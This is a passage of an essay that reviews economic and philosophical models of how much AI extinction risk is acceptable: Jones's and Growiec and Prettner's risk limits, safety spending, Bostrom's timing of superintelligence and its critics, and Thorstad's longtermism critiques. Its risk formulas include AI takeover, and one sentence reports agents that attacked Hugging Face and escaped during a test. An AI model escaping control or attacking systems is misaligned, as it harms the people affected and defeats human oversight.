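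p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance that this AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong, and p₄ that its goals can't be corrected later. Putting 50% on each gives a p(doom) of 19%. They don't claim to know these probabilities. Instead, they ask how much risk a planner acting for everyone's good would accept.

With growth of 30% after a takeover, a discount rate of 3% and their preferred gamma of 1.5, the planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly gives this as 0.0028%.) When gamma is 2, the limit is about 1.2 in 100,000, and with other growth and discount rates it falls as low as 1.4 in a million. If an AI is certain to cause extinction eventually and gamma is 1.5, the planner should build it only if extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover.

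At a gamma of 2, Jones's limit of 4.9% is more than 4,000 times Growiec and Prettner's, mostly because the two models scale utility differently. Jones chose his scale to match the observed value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of a bare minimum, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. When gamma is 2, this scale implies that people already have nearly all the well-being that wealth could bring, so almost no risk is worth taking for more. It also implies that a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion, compared with six years on Jones's scale.

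The last column of the next table uses their formula with Jones's starting value of 6. The 10% in the second row comes from applying Jones's formula to a value of gamma he didn't report.

| Gamma | Jones, 10% growth | Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth | The same, with a year of life worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.001% | 8% |

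The two models roughly agree once they value life in the same way. The limit of 1 in 100,000 is therefore weak evidence of how cautious people are, and it would be misleading to present it as the conclusion of standard economics.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that people with log utility would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Consumption in the model multiplies by eight in about seven years, so living on an eighth of it would put people only about seven years behind.

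### Evidence on curvature

Growiec and Prettner cite studies of individual behavior, most of which put gamma above 1. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, draws on other evidence and gets a lower number. He gives it in slides that carry the date 2023, although they discuss Jones's 2025 paper: Lashkari (2023), *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*

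Lashkari looks at how the value of a statistical life changes with income. In Jones's model, a 1% rise in income should raise that value by (gamma + 1/6)%, or about 2.2% when gamma is 2. Studies find an increase of only 0.5 to 1%, which implies a gamma of roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

When gamma is below 1, the benefits of wealth have no upper limit. If it is between 0.3 and 0.8, as Lashkari's evidence implies, then with 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, society should never stop running the AI, even though extinction becomes increasingly likely. Jones calls a similar result "unappealing" and prefers values above 1, but disliking a conclusion isn't evidence about what people want. A better reason to doubt the low values is that the income studies compare people at today's incomes, so they may reveal little about the value of becoming 50 times richer. The same doubt applies to the studies that support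 higher values.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. He starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting back economic activity, which reduced GDP by nearly 4%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so spending a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be reasonable.

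As Jones admits, the comparison is loose because the pandemic was short and few people think 4% was exactly the right amount. Chevalier adds that people who stayed home mainly protected themselves, whereas a country that pays for AI safety protects everyone, including people in countries that pay nothing.

His second argument starts from the value of a life, $10 million. To avoid a 1% risk of death, a person should be willing to pay 1% of that, or $100,000, which is more than annual output per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, it comes to around 5 or 6% of GDP a year. But this is the most that people should pay to remove the whole 1% risk, and the right amount depends on how far the money would lower it.

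For his main estimate, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction within about ten years. He also assumes that spending can at most halve this risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. He concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best annual spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was tiny or the spending did too little. According to the published chapter's summary, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

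The 15.8% is hard to square with a value of $10 million per life:

cost: 15.8% × $85,000 × 10 years = about $134,000 per person

benefit: 0.33% × $10 million = about $33,000 per person

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the draft of March 2025, which measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption. When both are measured in years, the first dollar of spending brings only about 40 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend in the main example is zero. If the risk were 5% instead of 1%, the best amount would be about 8% of GDP a year. Lashkari also contrasts the main estimate, nearly $14,000 per person, with the $1,000 given by a rule of thumb in the same paper.

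None of this rules out smaller sums. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the work, describes him as having shown that it would be worth paying $100 billion to reduce the risk significantly. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans come to $3,400 trillion, so that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by

$100 billion ÷ $3,400 trillion = 0.003 percentage points

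That is a low bar, although nobody has shown that $100 billion of safety research would clear it.

Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development too. Gans goes further and claims that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. If he is right, the main downside of safety would be the delay to growth and new medicines, which Jones's spending model leaves out.

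### What asteroid defense implies

Chevalier checks the $10 million figure against what governments actually do about another extinction risk. In 2022, NASA's DART mission deliberately crashed into an asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier estimates that US spending on such work has halved the danger from asteroids, which lowered the chance of one wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. She puts the cost at a generous $3 billion. The value of a life implied by that spending is

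$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million) = about $0.75 million

Jones uses $7.5 million for a risk ten years away, because people will have fewer years left by then. Chevalier's figure is a tenth of that.

Her calculation is deliberately rough. She treats asteroids that could destroy a single city as if they would kill every American. Counting only those large enough to threaten civilization raises the implied value to about $1.2 million. But the protection should last much longer than ten years and also covers people abroad, both of which would lower the value.

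People may care a lot about extinction even when the budget for preventing it is low. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of Americans thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defense at all. She suggests that voters may find it hard to judge whether spending on very unlikely disasters is sufficient. This would be harder still for AI, because experts disagree about the probability. She also raises the possibility that people see extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths. Growiec and Prettner think people have reason to see it as worse, because when one person dies, others can still have children.

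Chevalier still calls Jones's main conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, close to "incontrovertible". Even at $0.75 million per life, $100 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the risk by about 0.04 percentage points.

### Who gains and who decides

Each of these calculations has one planner choosing for identical people, but real people differ in how much they would gain. In Jones's first model, with a gamma of 2 and a 1% yearly risk, an average American should want to run the AI for 4.5 years. Someone who consumes half the average should want about 11 years, and someone who consumes twice the average should never want to start. Jones therefore expects people in poor countries, and poorer people in rich ones, to be more willing to take the risk.

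That result assumes everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If the gains go mostly to people who own AI companies, a worker whose pay never rises faces the same risk of death and gets nothing in return. Poor people's willingness to accept the risk is therefore a weak argument for building AI unless they will share in the gains.

Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and company executives will make the choice, and that they may fear existential risk much less than most people do.

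Under Jones's stopping rule, competition between countries increases the risk. Suppose five equal countries each run an AI that adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly extinction risk, for the same 1% total as before. Each country can remove only its own 0.2 points by stopping, and it counts only its own people, so it continues until the value of life reaches 10 ÷ 0.2, or 50. When gamma is 2, that takes about 20 years, and the total risk reaches 18%. If the five decided together, they would stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%.

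Chevalier also worries that if the United States holds back its own AI, poorer countries that value quick growth more highly might respond by taking greater risks. Her evidence from asteroids is mixed. The United States and Europe have cooperated on missions, but other countries spend almost nothing and benefit anyway.

### Which conclusions hold up

The largest acceptable risk depends so much on the curvature of utility and the value of life that no single percentage is useful. It also depends on how much growth AI would bring. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 3.5% a year if AI advances rapidly, compared with 2.5% overall. With those rates in Jones's second model, the acceptable risk is about 6% under log utility and 1.2% when gamma is 2. A non-expert who puts the risk between 0.4% and 25% can't tell from these results whether to go ahead.

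Some results hold across a wider range of assumptions. Lower mortality raises the acceptable risk at every value of gamma Jones tried, and when gamma is 2 or more, it matters far more than any amount of extra consumption. This counts against ranking economic output above the concerns of individual people, because growth has value in these models only through its effect on people's lives. Some safety spending is also justified even if the value of life is cut tenfold, provided the spending reduces the risk at least slightly. That conclusion doesn't depend on counting the welfare of future generations.

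Jones's second model compares adopting a risky AI now with never adopting it, but he notes that it may be best to wait until people have made the AI safer. Suppose that gamma is 2, the AI would raise growth to 10%, and the risk of extinction is 5%. By his formula, a five-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk to about 4.5%. If the AI would also halve the death rate, the delay would have to lower the risk to about 2.1%.

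## Weighing extinction risk against longer lives for people now alive

In Jones's models, longer lives justify far more extinction risk than extra consumption does. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive if they care only about how long and how well they will live. His earlier work persuaded many people to put existential risk first, but he had touched on this question before. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, notes that concern for present people favors speed, because advanced technology might save some who would otherwise die this century.

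### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some opponents of superintelligence compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that this makes refusing sound safe, when about 170,000 people die every day. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, she can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation might kill her, but if it succeeds, she gains many years in better health. He argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging, so choosing not to build it also leads to death.

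Bostrom's comparison to a surgical patient fits some people better than others. His patient has months to live, while the average person has about 40 years, so most people have time to wait for a better surgeon.

### The simplest model

Suppose people must choose between launching superintelligence today and never launching it, and that a launch has a probability *p* of killing everyone at once. Launching raises average life expectancy if

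(1 − *p*) × years left with superintelligence > years left without it

Bostrom assumes 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so *p* has to be below

1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97.1%

The 40-year figure is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus its median age of just over 30. It is probably a little low, because people who have reached 30 can expect to live past 73. The 1,400-year figure is based on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07% a year. If everyone's risk stayed at that level, people would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average.

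Neither number needs to be exact. The limit is 96.4% with 50 years instead of 40, and 92% with 500 years instead of 1,400. The result depends much more on the assumption that superintelligence would stop everyone from aging as soon as a launch succeeded.

Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97% risk of extinction is acceptable, although his table with the 97.1% figure has the heading "Acceptable AI-risk". He told one critic that the model shows only how launching would change life expectancy under these assumptions, and he writes that the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

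### Choosing a date

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while researchers make it safer. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but people go on dying of other causes. If one ignores the tiny death rate after a successful launch, another year of waiting is worthwhile when

yearly fall in risk > yearly death rate × chance that a launch would succeed

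If people have an average of 40 years left to live, their death rate is 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. If the extinction risk from AI is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, a one-year delay lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. Against that is the 2.5% chance of dying during the year, multiplied by the 80% chance that AI would not have caused extinction, which is also 2 points. The benefit and harm of waiting are almost equal, and the exact formula gives a best delay of eight months.

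Bostrom then adds to the model to make it more realistic. In the next table, safety work again removes a tenth of the risk each year, and each row includes the additions from the rows above it. The delays are Bostrom's own figures, and the limits in the second column follow from his formulas.

| Version of the model | Highest risk worth taking, if the choice is now or never | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
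|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count less (3% a year) | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life is twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year is worth less than the last | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting future years of life at 3% a year alone cuts the limit from 97% to 44%. At that rate, a year of life a century from now counts for only about a twentieth as much as one today, so most of the 1,400 years add very little.

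A better life after launch is a reason to hurry. But even if that life were infinitely good, launching immediately would be right only if the risk were below about 34%, because at higher risks waiting would improve people's chances of reaching it. If life after launch would be sufficiently better, discounting also becomes a reason to hurry, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

The last row reflects how few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom takes his measure of this caution from health economics. Leaving discounting aside, a person with the preferences he assumes and 40 years left would refuse that toss, but would accept one between dying now and living 102 more years. Anyone who would also refuse the second toss is more cautious than he assumes.

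The launch is still risky after waiting. In the last version, if the risk starts at 50%, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to 20.6%. Very slow safety progress also favors an early launch, because waiting then reduces the risk very little.

### How many people die during a delay

The death rate in these models is too high for judging a short delay. Bostrom gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, whatever their age. But about 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), which is only 0.75% of the 8.3 billion now alive. Most people are young or middle-aged and won't die for decades. The rate will rise as they age, so 2.5% is reasonable as a long-run average, but the harm from waiting one more year depends on who would die in that year.

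The correction changes the results a good deal. In the first version of the model, with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months at a death rate of 2.5%, between eight and nine years at 1%, and about 11 years at 0.75%. The next table uses Bostrom's formula to give the rate of safety progress above which some delay is worthwhile, given a reader's own estimate of the risk.

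| Risk if launched now | Yearly cut in risk needed, at a 2.5% death rate | Yearly cut needed, at a 0.75% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 49% |
| 5% | 37% | 12% |
| 10% | 20% | 6% |
| 25% | 7% | 2% |

So even someone who accepts 1,400-year lives and counts only people now alive could favor a delay at Hubinger's 10% if safety work removes more than about 6% of the risk each year. Nobody has measured how fast safety work reduces the risk. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on his website, Bostrom calls it clear that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the forum version, he calls this only plausible, which fits the evidence better.

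### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause briefly before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up at that point, because researchers could study the real system and use its abilities.

In one of his scenarios, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. A starting risk of 20% would fall to about 10% in the first 16 months, but only to about 8% over the following five years, so the best pause is 16 months. For a starting risk of 5%, the best pause would be under four months, and for 1% there would be no pause. If the system were still five years away, the best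 course in the model would be to build it at once, if possible, and then pause for the same 16 months.

The advice to hurry depends on these rates, which Bostrom chose as illustrations. His model also assumes that a catastrophe can happen only at launch. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, and a far more capable system might cause a catastrophe in the laboratory during the pause.

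He also models a pause in which developers test the system and launch sooner if it keeps passing. A system with a 20% risk would have an 80% chance of passing each test, so the tests mainly catch clearly terrible systems. He adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results.

### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programs that the rules exempt. Computer chips could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary halt could also turn into a permanent ban, or require surveillance and control that continue after they are no longer needed.

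The kind of pause matters too. A leading company could use its lead over competitors to do extra safety work, and the pause would end by itself when they caught up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive, but he thinks the current lead is only a few months. A government ban could last longer, but it would carry a greater risk of bureaucracy and of work shifting to the military. An international ban might prevent some of these problems, but it would be harder to end because no country would still be developing the technology.

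These warnings are sensible, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of the problems is, so they can't show that a pause would be worse than no pause. He also lists only the ways a pause can go wrong, though racing ahead can go wrong in many ways too.

### Who would gain from speed

People who agreed about the risk would still disagree about the launch date. In the first version of the model, with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about four years. Poor people have reason to accept more risk, as in Jones's model, and so do people in pain. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to those who are worse off, as many ethical theories do, favors an earlier launch.

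Some might reply that the young deserve more protection because someone who has lived to 70 has had a full life, which would make the best date much later. Bostrom rejects this view because old age seems unattractive mainly when it comes with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but the researchers didn't ask them whether they would risk everyone else's lives to live several more centuries.

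An average also doesn't show who benefits. Suppose only one person in ten could get the treatment, and everyone else kept their 40 years. The average after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the simplest model would still justify a 77% risk of extinction, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that *p* could also stand for the expected share of people who die. One reader pointed out that the model would then favor a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people, about eight billion, if the other 3% got lives of 1,400 years. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than 40.

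Bostrom answered that a model of life expectancy leaves out distribution, and that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance. He also noted that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These are good reasons to reject the deal, but they also show that a gain in average life expectancy can't by itself justify a launch. The reader added that the deal would at least leave survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% chance of extinction is worse than the deal.

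### Children, future people and consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent", although he admires much of Bostrom's earlier work. He complains that Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today, and mostly counts their well-being instead of what they want. He thinks most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey showing whether people would want the trade.

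Häggström accurately reports that in some of the paper's cases, launching immediately is best even at a 95% risk. Those cases assume that safety never improves and that the future is not discounted. If safety never improves but the discount rate is 3%, never launching is best in the same model at a risk of 50% or more.

Forum readers made a similar complaint about preferences, pointing out that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom answers that a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while young people might prefer an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents, so these preferences could roughly cancel out. Häggström replies, convincingly, that this answer covers only relatives who are already alive, and that he also cares about generations that don't exist yet.

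Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula then allows a delay of almost 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to about 6%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, used a similar model and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But he also worried that selfish decision-makers would accept a higher risk.

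Another reader suggested that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they might have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and nobody would be here now. Bostrom says he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the correct one. He treats it as one theory in a "moral parliament", a way of making decisions that gives each of several ethical theories some influence. He thinks it helps to work out what each theory implies before combining them.

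Häggström's strongest objection concerns consent. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and he points out that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't discuss this. In the comments on the paper, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it leaves open how eight billion people with different interests could agree to a launch, or what developers should do if most of them refuse.

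Häggström also fears that policymakers will remember the conclusion and forget the limits. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) introduced the paper by quoting its abstract, where Bostrom writes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short forum commentary, adds that many Western politicians are old, so they have a personal reason to hurry. It also criticizes the model for leaving out results worse than extinction, such as a permanent victory for one's political enemies.

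### If AI doesn't bring very long lives

A reader may well doubt that any technology will let people live for 1,400 years, so the next table varies only the benefit. It uses the first version of Bostrom's model, with his 2.5% death rate and safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year.

| Average years left if AI goes well (40 without it) | Highest risk worth taking, if the choice is now or never | Best delay at a 5% risk | Best delay at a 20% risk |
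|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | None | 8 months |
| 60 | 33% | None | 11 years |
| 45 | 11% | 8 years | 21 years |
| 41 | 2.4% | 22 years | 36 years |

If the only alternative were never to build superintelligence, fairly small medical gains would justify some risk. To justify building it, a person who puts the risk at 0.4% would need to expect only about two extra months of life, and one who puts it at 25% about 13 extra years. But when waiting is possible, smaller medical gains make a long delay much more attractive, because people lose fewer years of life by waiting.

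Someone who expects better lives instead of longer ones can use the same method. If life became twice as good but not longer, the now-or-never limit would be 50%. In Jones's model with a gamma of 2, unlimited wealth makes life one-sixth better, so the limit would be only 14%.

Longer lives could also come from ordinary medical research or more limited AI, and Bostrom accepts that this would weaken the case for hurrying to build superintelligence. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive to benefit. One critic objected that he never estimates the probability of such a breakthrough. For a person who wants a longer life, that probability matters nearly as much as p(doom), because it determines how much she would lose by waiting.

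## Whether existential risk should rank above economic and individual concerns

Bostrom counts only people now alive in his model of when to launch superintelligence. Many people who rank existential risk first do so because extinction would also prevent every life that might have come later. The proposed order puts existential risk above economic concerns, and economic concerns above individual ones. Each ranking needs its own argument, since a person can accept the first and reject the second.

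### A two-year slowdown

In a hypothetical case, several governments agree to slow frontier AI development for two years. Because new medicines arrive later, 400,000 people die, and the world loses $1.2 trillion in output. The deaths would add about 0.3% to the number of people who die in two years anyway, and the lost output is roughly 1% of what the world produces in one year.

If only the 8.3 billion people now alive count, and money doesn't, the slowdown breaks even when it lowers the risk of extinction by

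400,000 ÷ 8.3 billion = 0.005 percentage points

To include the money, a person has to put a dollar value on a life. US agencies use about $10 million, but most people are far poorer than Americans and would pay much less to reduce their own risk. At $1 million a life, $1.2 trillion equals 1.2 million lives, which brings the total loss to 1.6 million lives and the break-even point to 0.019 percentage points.

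Someone who puts the existential risk at 5%, and treats all of it as extinction, would only need to believe that the slowdown removes about 1/260 of that risk to consider it worthwhile. An ordinary comparison of benefits and losses can therefore justify a serious precaution, without a rule that puts existential risk first. Bostrom's earlier work offers a reason to give existential risk much more weight than this comparison does.

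### Counting people who don't exist yet

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked what slow technological progress means for a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total well-being they produce. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about ten trillion stars, each able to support ten billion people. By his estimate, every second that humanity delays settling it prevents more than ten trillion possible lives.

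This looks like an argument for hurrying, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction wastes all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, one percentage point of existential risk is as bad as a delay of

0.01 × 1 billion years = 10 million years

A utilitarian should therefore make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

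Bostrom made an exception for the person-affecting view, which doesn't count possible future lives. If nobody now alive will live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person. He thought this was roughly as large a disaster as poverty, hunger and disease, so it would be a very important concern but wouldn't dominate all others. By his reasoning, someone who holds the person-affecting view may have no reason to put existential risk ahead of everything else.

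In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he left out space travel. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives to 100, there will be 10¹⁶ more lives, or ten thousand trillion. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 100 million lives

Bostrom also proposed that people who care equally about all generations should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any future without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule maxipok.

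Maxipok depends on the assumption that nearly all possible futures are either very good or very bad, which Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls Dichotomy. If that were true, only the chance of ending up in the good group would matter. But humanity might survive and still do far worse than it could, for example because a few people own nearly everything and nobody can remove them. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that many actions can affect how well the distant future goes without changing existential risk, so following maxipok alone could do harm. Even someone who cares mainly about the distant future therefore has reason to care who controls AI and who benefits from it.

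### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully and that more good lives are better. He argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are still far too high.

He first objects that the risk of extinction recurs every century, whereas Bostrom's calculation treats it as a danger that people can reduce once and for all. A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century has to be about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20% for this century alone. The reduction that Bostrom presents as minute would therefore require cutting the risk by a factor of around 100,000 in this century and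 every future one, and people today can't do much about the risk in the year 50,000.

The second mistake is to ignore all the other dangers. If humanity survives one threat, another may end it soon afterwards, so the rescue gains fewer lives. With the same risk in every century, a reduction in this century's risk gains

lives gained = risk reduction × people per century ÷ risk per century

If ten billion people live in each century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point gains 10 billion lives if the risk is 1% per century, but only 500 million if it is 20%. So reducing the risk now gains less if the future is more dangerous, as Thorstad also argues in *High risk, low reward*. If Hubinger's 10% risk per decade continued forever, humanity would last another 95 years on average.

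These corrections can change which projects look worthwhile. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that spending $250 billion on protection against engineered diseases might save a year of life for as little as 13 cents. Thorstad recalculates this with a 20% total risk per century and protection that lasts only for this century. A year of life then costs $250 to $1,000 in the most favorable of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three models and at least $35,000 in the other two, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

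Thorstad's third objection is that Bostrom counts how many people Earth could support, although far fewer may live there. Birth rates have fallen below two children per woman in most rich countries and keep falling elsewhere. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world settles at a birth rate of 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Bostrom's figure is over 300,000 times higher.

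The next table applies these numbers to the two-year slowdown, leaving out the money.

| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Smallest worthwhile risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8.3 billion | 0.005 points |
| People now alive and 30 billion still to be born | 38 billion | 0.001 points |
| Ten billion people per century, with a 20% risk in each | 50 billion | 0.0008 points |
| Ten billion people per century, with a 1% risk in each | 1 trillion | 0.00004 points |
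| Bostrom's 2013 scenario | 10,000 trillion | 0.000000004 points |

In the second and third rows, counting future people makes the case for the slowdown about five or six times stronger. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the factor of a million in the last row.

Thorstad's opponents can reply that if people learn to control advanced AI, the risk might fall to almost nothing and stay there. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis. He agrees that it could restore the enormous numbers, but he doubts it is true. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to him, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years.

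Even a small chance of a long future can be enough for future generations to outweigh every other concern. Someone who gives a 1% probability to Bostrom's scenario, in which humanity is safe for a billion years once it survives this century, should count 100 trillion expected future lives. The slowdown would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by four in a billion. The conclusion can therefore depend on whether a person gives the scenario 1% or practically zero, and nobody has good evidence for either.

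### Very small probabilities of very large benefits

Expected value reasoning can go badly wrong when a huge benefit has a tiny probability. Philosophers illustrate this with an unarmed mugger who asks a man for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow and use magic to give him trillions of years of happiness. The man thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability the man gives to the promise, the mugger can offer enough happiness that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call accepting such bets fanaticism.

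One response to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous gain or loss outweighs everything else, is to ignore probabilities below some level, such as one in a million. But if a thousand laboratories each added a one-in-ten-million risk of extinction, this rule would let all of them continue, although together they would add a risk of about one in 10,000.

Most experts' estimates of the existential risk from AI are not tiny, though the effect of a single policy on that risk may be. This is normal in public safety. A new rule for smoke alarms may lower a family's chance of dying in a fire by less than one in a million, and governments still have good reason to adopt it.

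The comparison works only if someone can estimate how much a measure changes the risk. Safety officials can compare thousands of homes with and without alarms, but nobody can tell whether a particular AI law would lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion or raise it by that much. In a calculation that uses Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives, a guess about that difference adds or subtracts ten million expected lives. Thorstad adds that if earlier estimates missed three important factors, they may well have missed others.

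### A case that leaves future generations out

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, agree that preventing catastrophes deserves far more money, but they don't want governments to use Bostrom's argument. The argument depends on a premise many people reject, that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. It would also justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as raising taxes steeply, cutting pensions and medical care, and paying some people to live permanently underground so that they could rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley point out that voters would soon remove any government that tried this.

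They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead and count only American lives. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, so each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in one. They propose a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. If it lowered the risk of catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They use the lowest government value for a life and discount the benefit at 7% a year because it comes later:

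181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if benefits to everyone else are excluded.

The calculation is cautious except for the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe, which is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They call this "a low bar" and think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely.

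Most of the money in their package is for biological threats, where the evidence is better. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has had about one pandemic that bad per century. Spending up to $32 billion a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points, and this calculation doesn't require a forecast about extinction. AI has no comparable record, and it gets at most $10 billion of the package. By their method, that spending is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points.

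That is a good argument for funding AI safety research but a much weaker one for slowing AI down, which would cost far more than $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the extreme policy. That may be true of pandemics, but it is harder to believe about AI if Joshua Gans is right that the only known way to deal with superintelligence is to slow progress dramatically. Shulman and Thornley themselves list paying researchers to stop working on dangerous technologies among the extreme measures.

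### Gardiner's conditions for caution

All these calculations need a probability. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when people can describe the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities. *'We simply do not know'* notes that some people see the threat of extinction from AI this way. Some philosophers think such cases call for a different decision rule.

The best-known candidate is the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a version from a 1998 conference, which says that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect. It places the burden of proof on those who propose the activity, not the public. The principle contradicts itself when applied strictly to AI. Building superintelligence threatens human health, but so does a slowdown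 that delays medicines, and neither side can prove its choice is safe.

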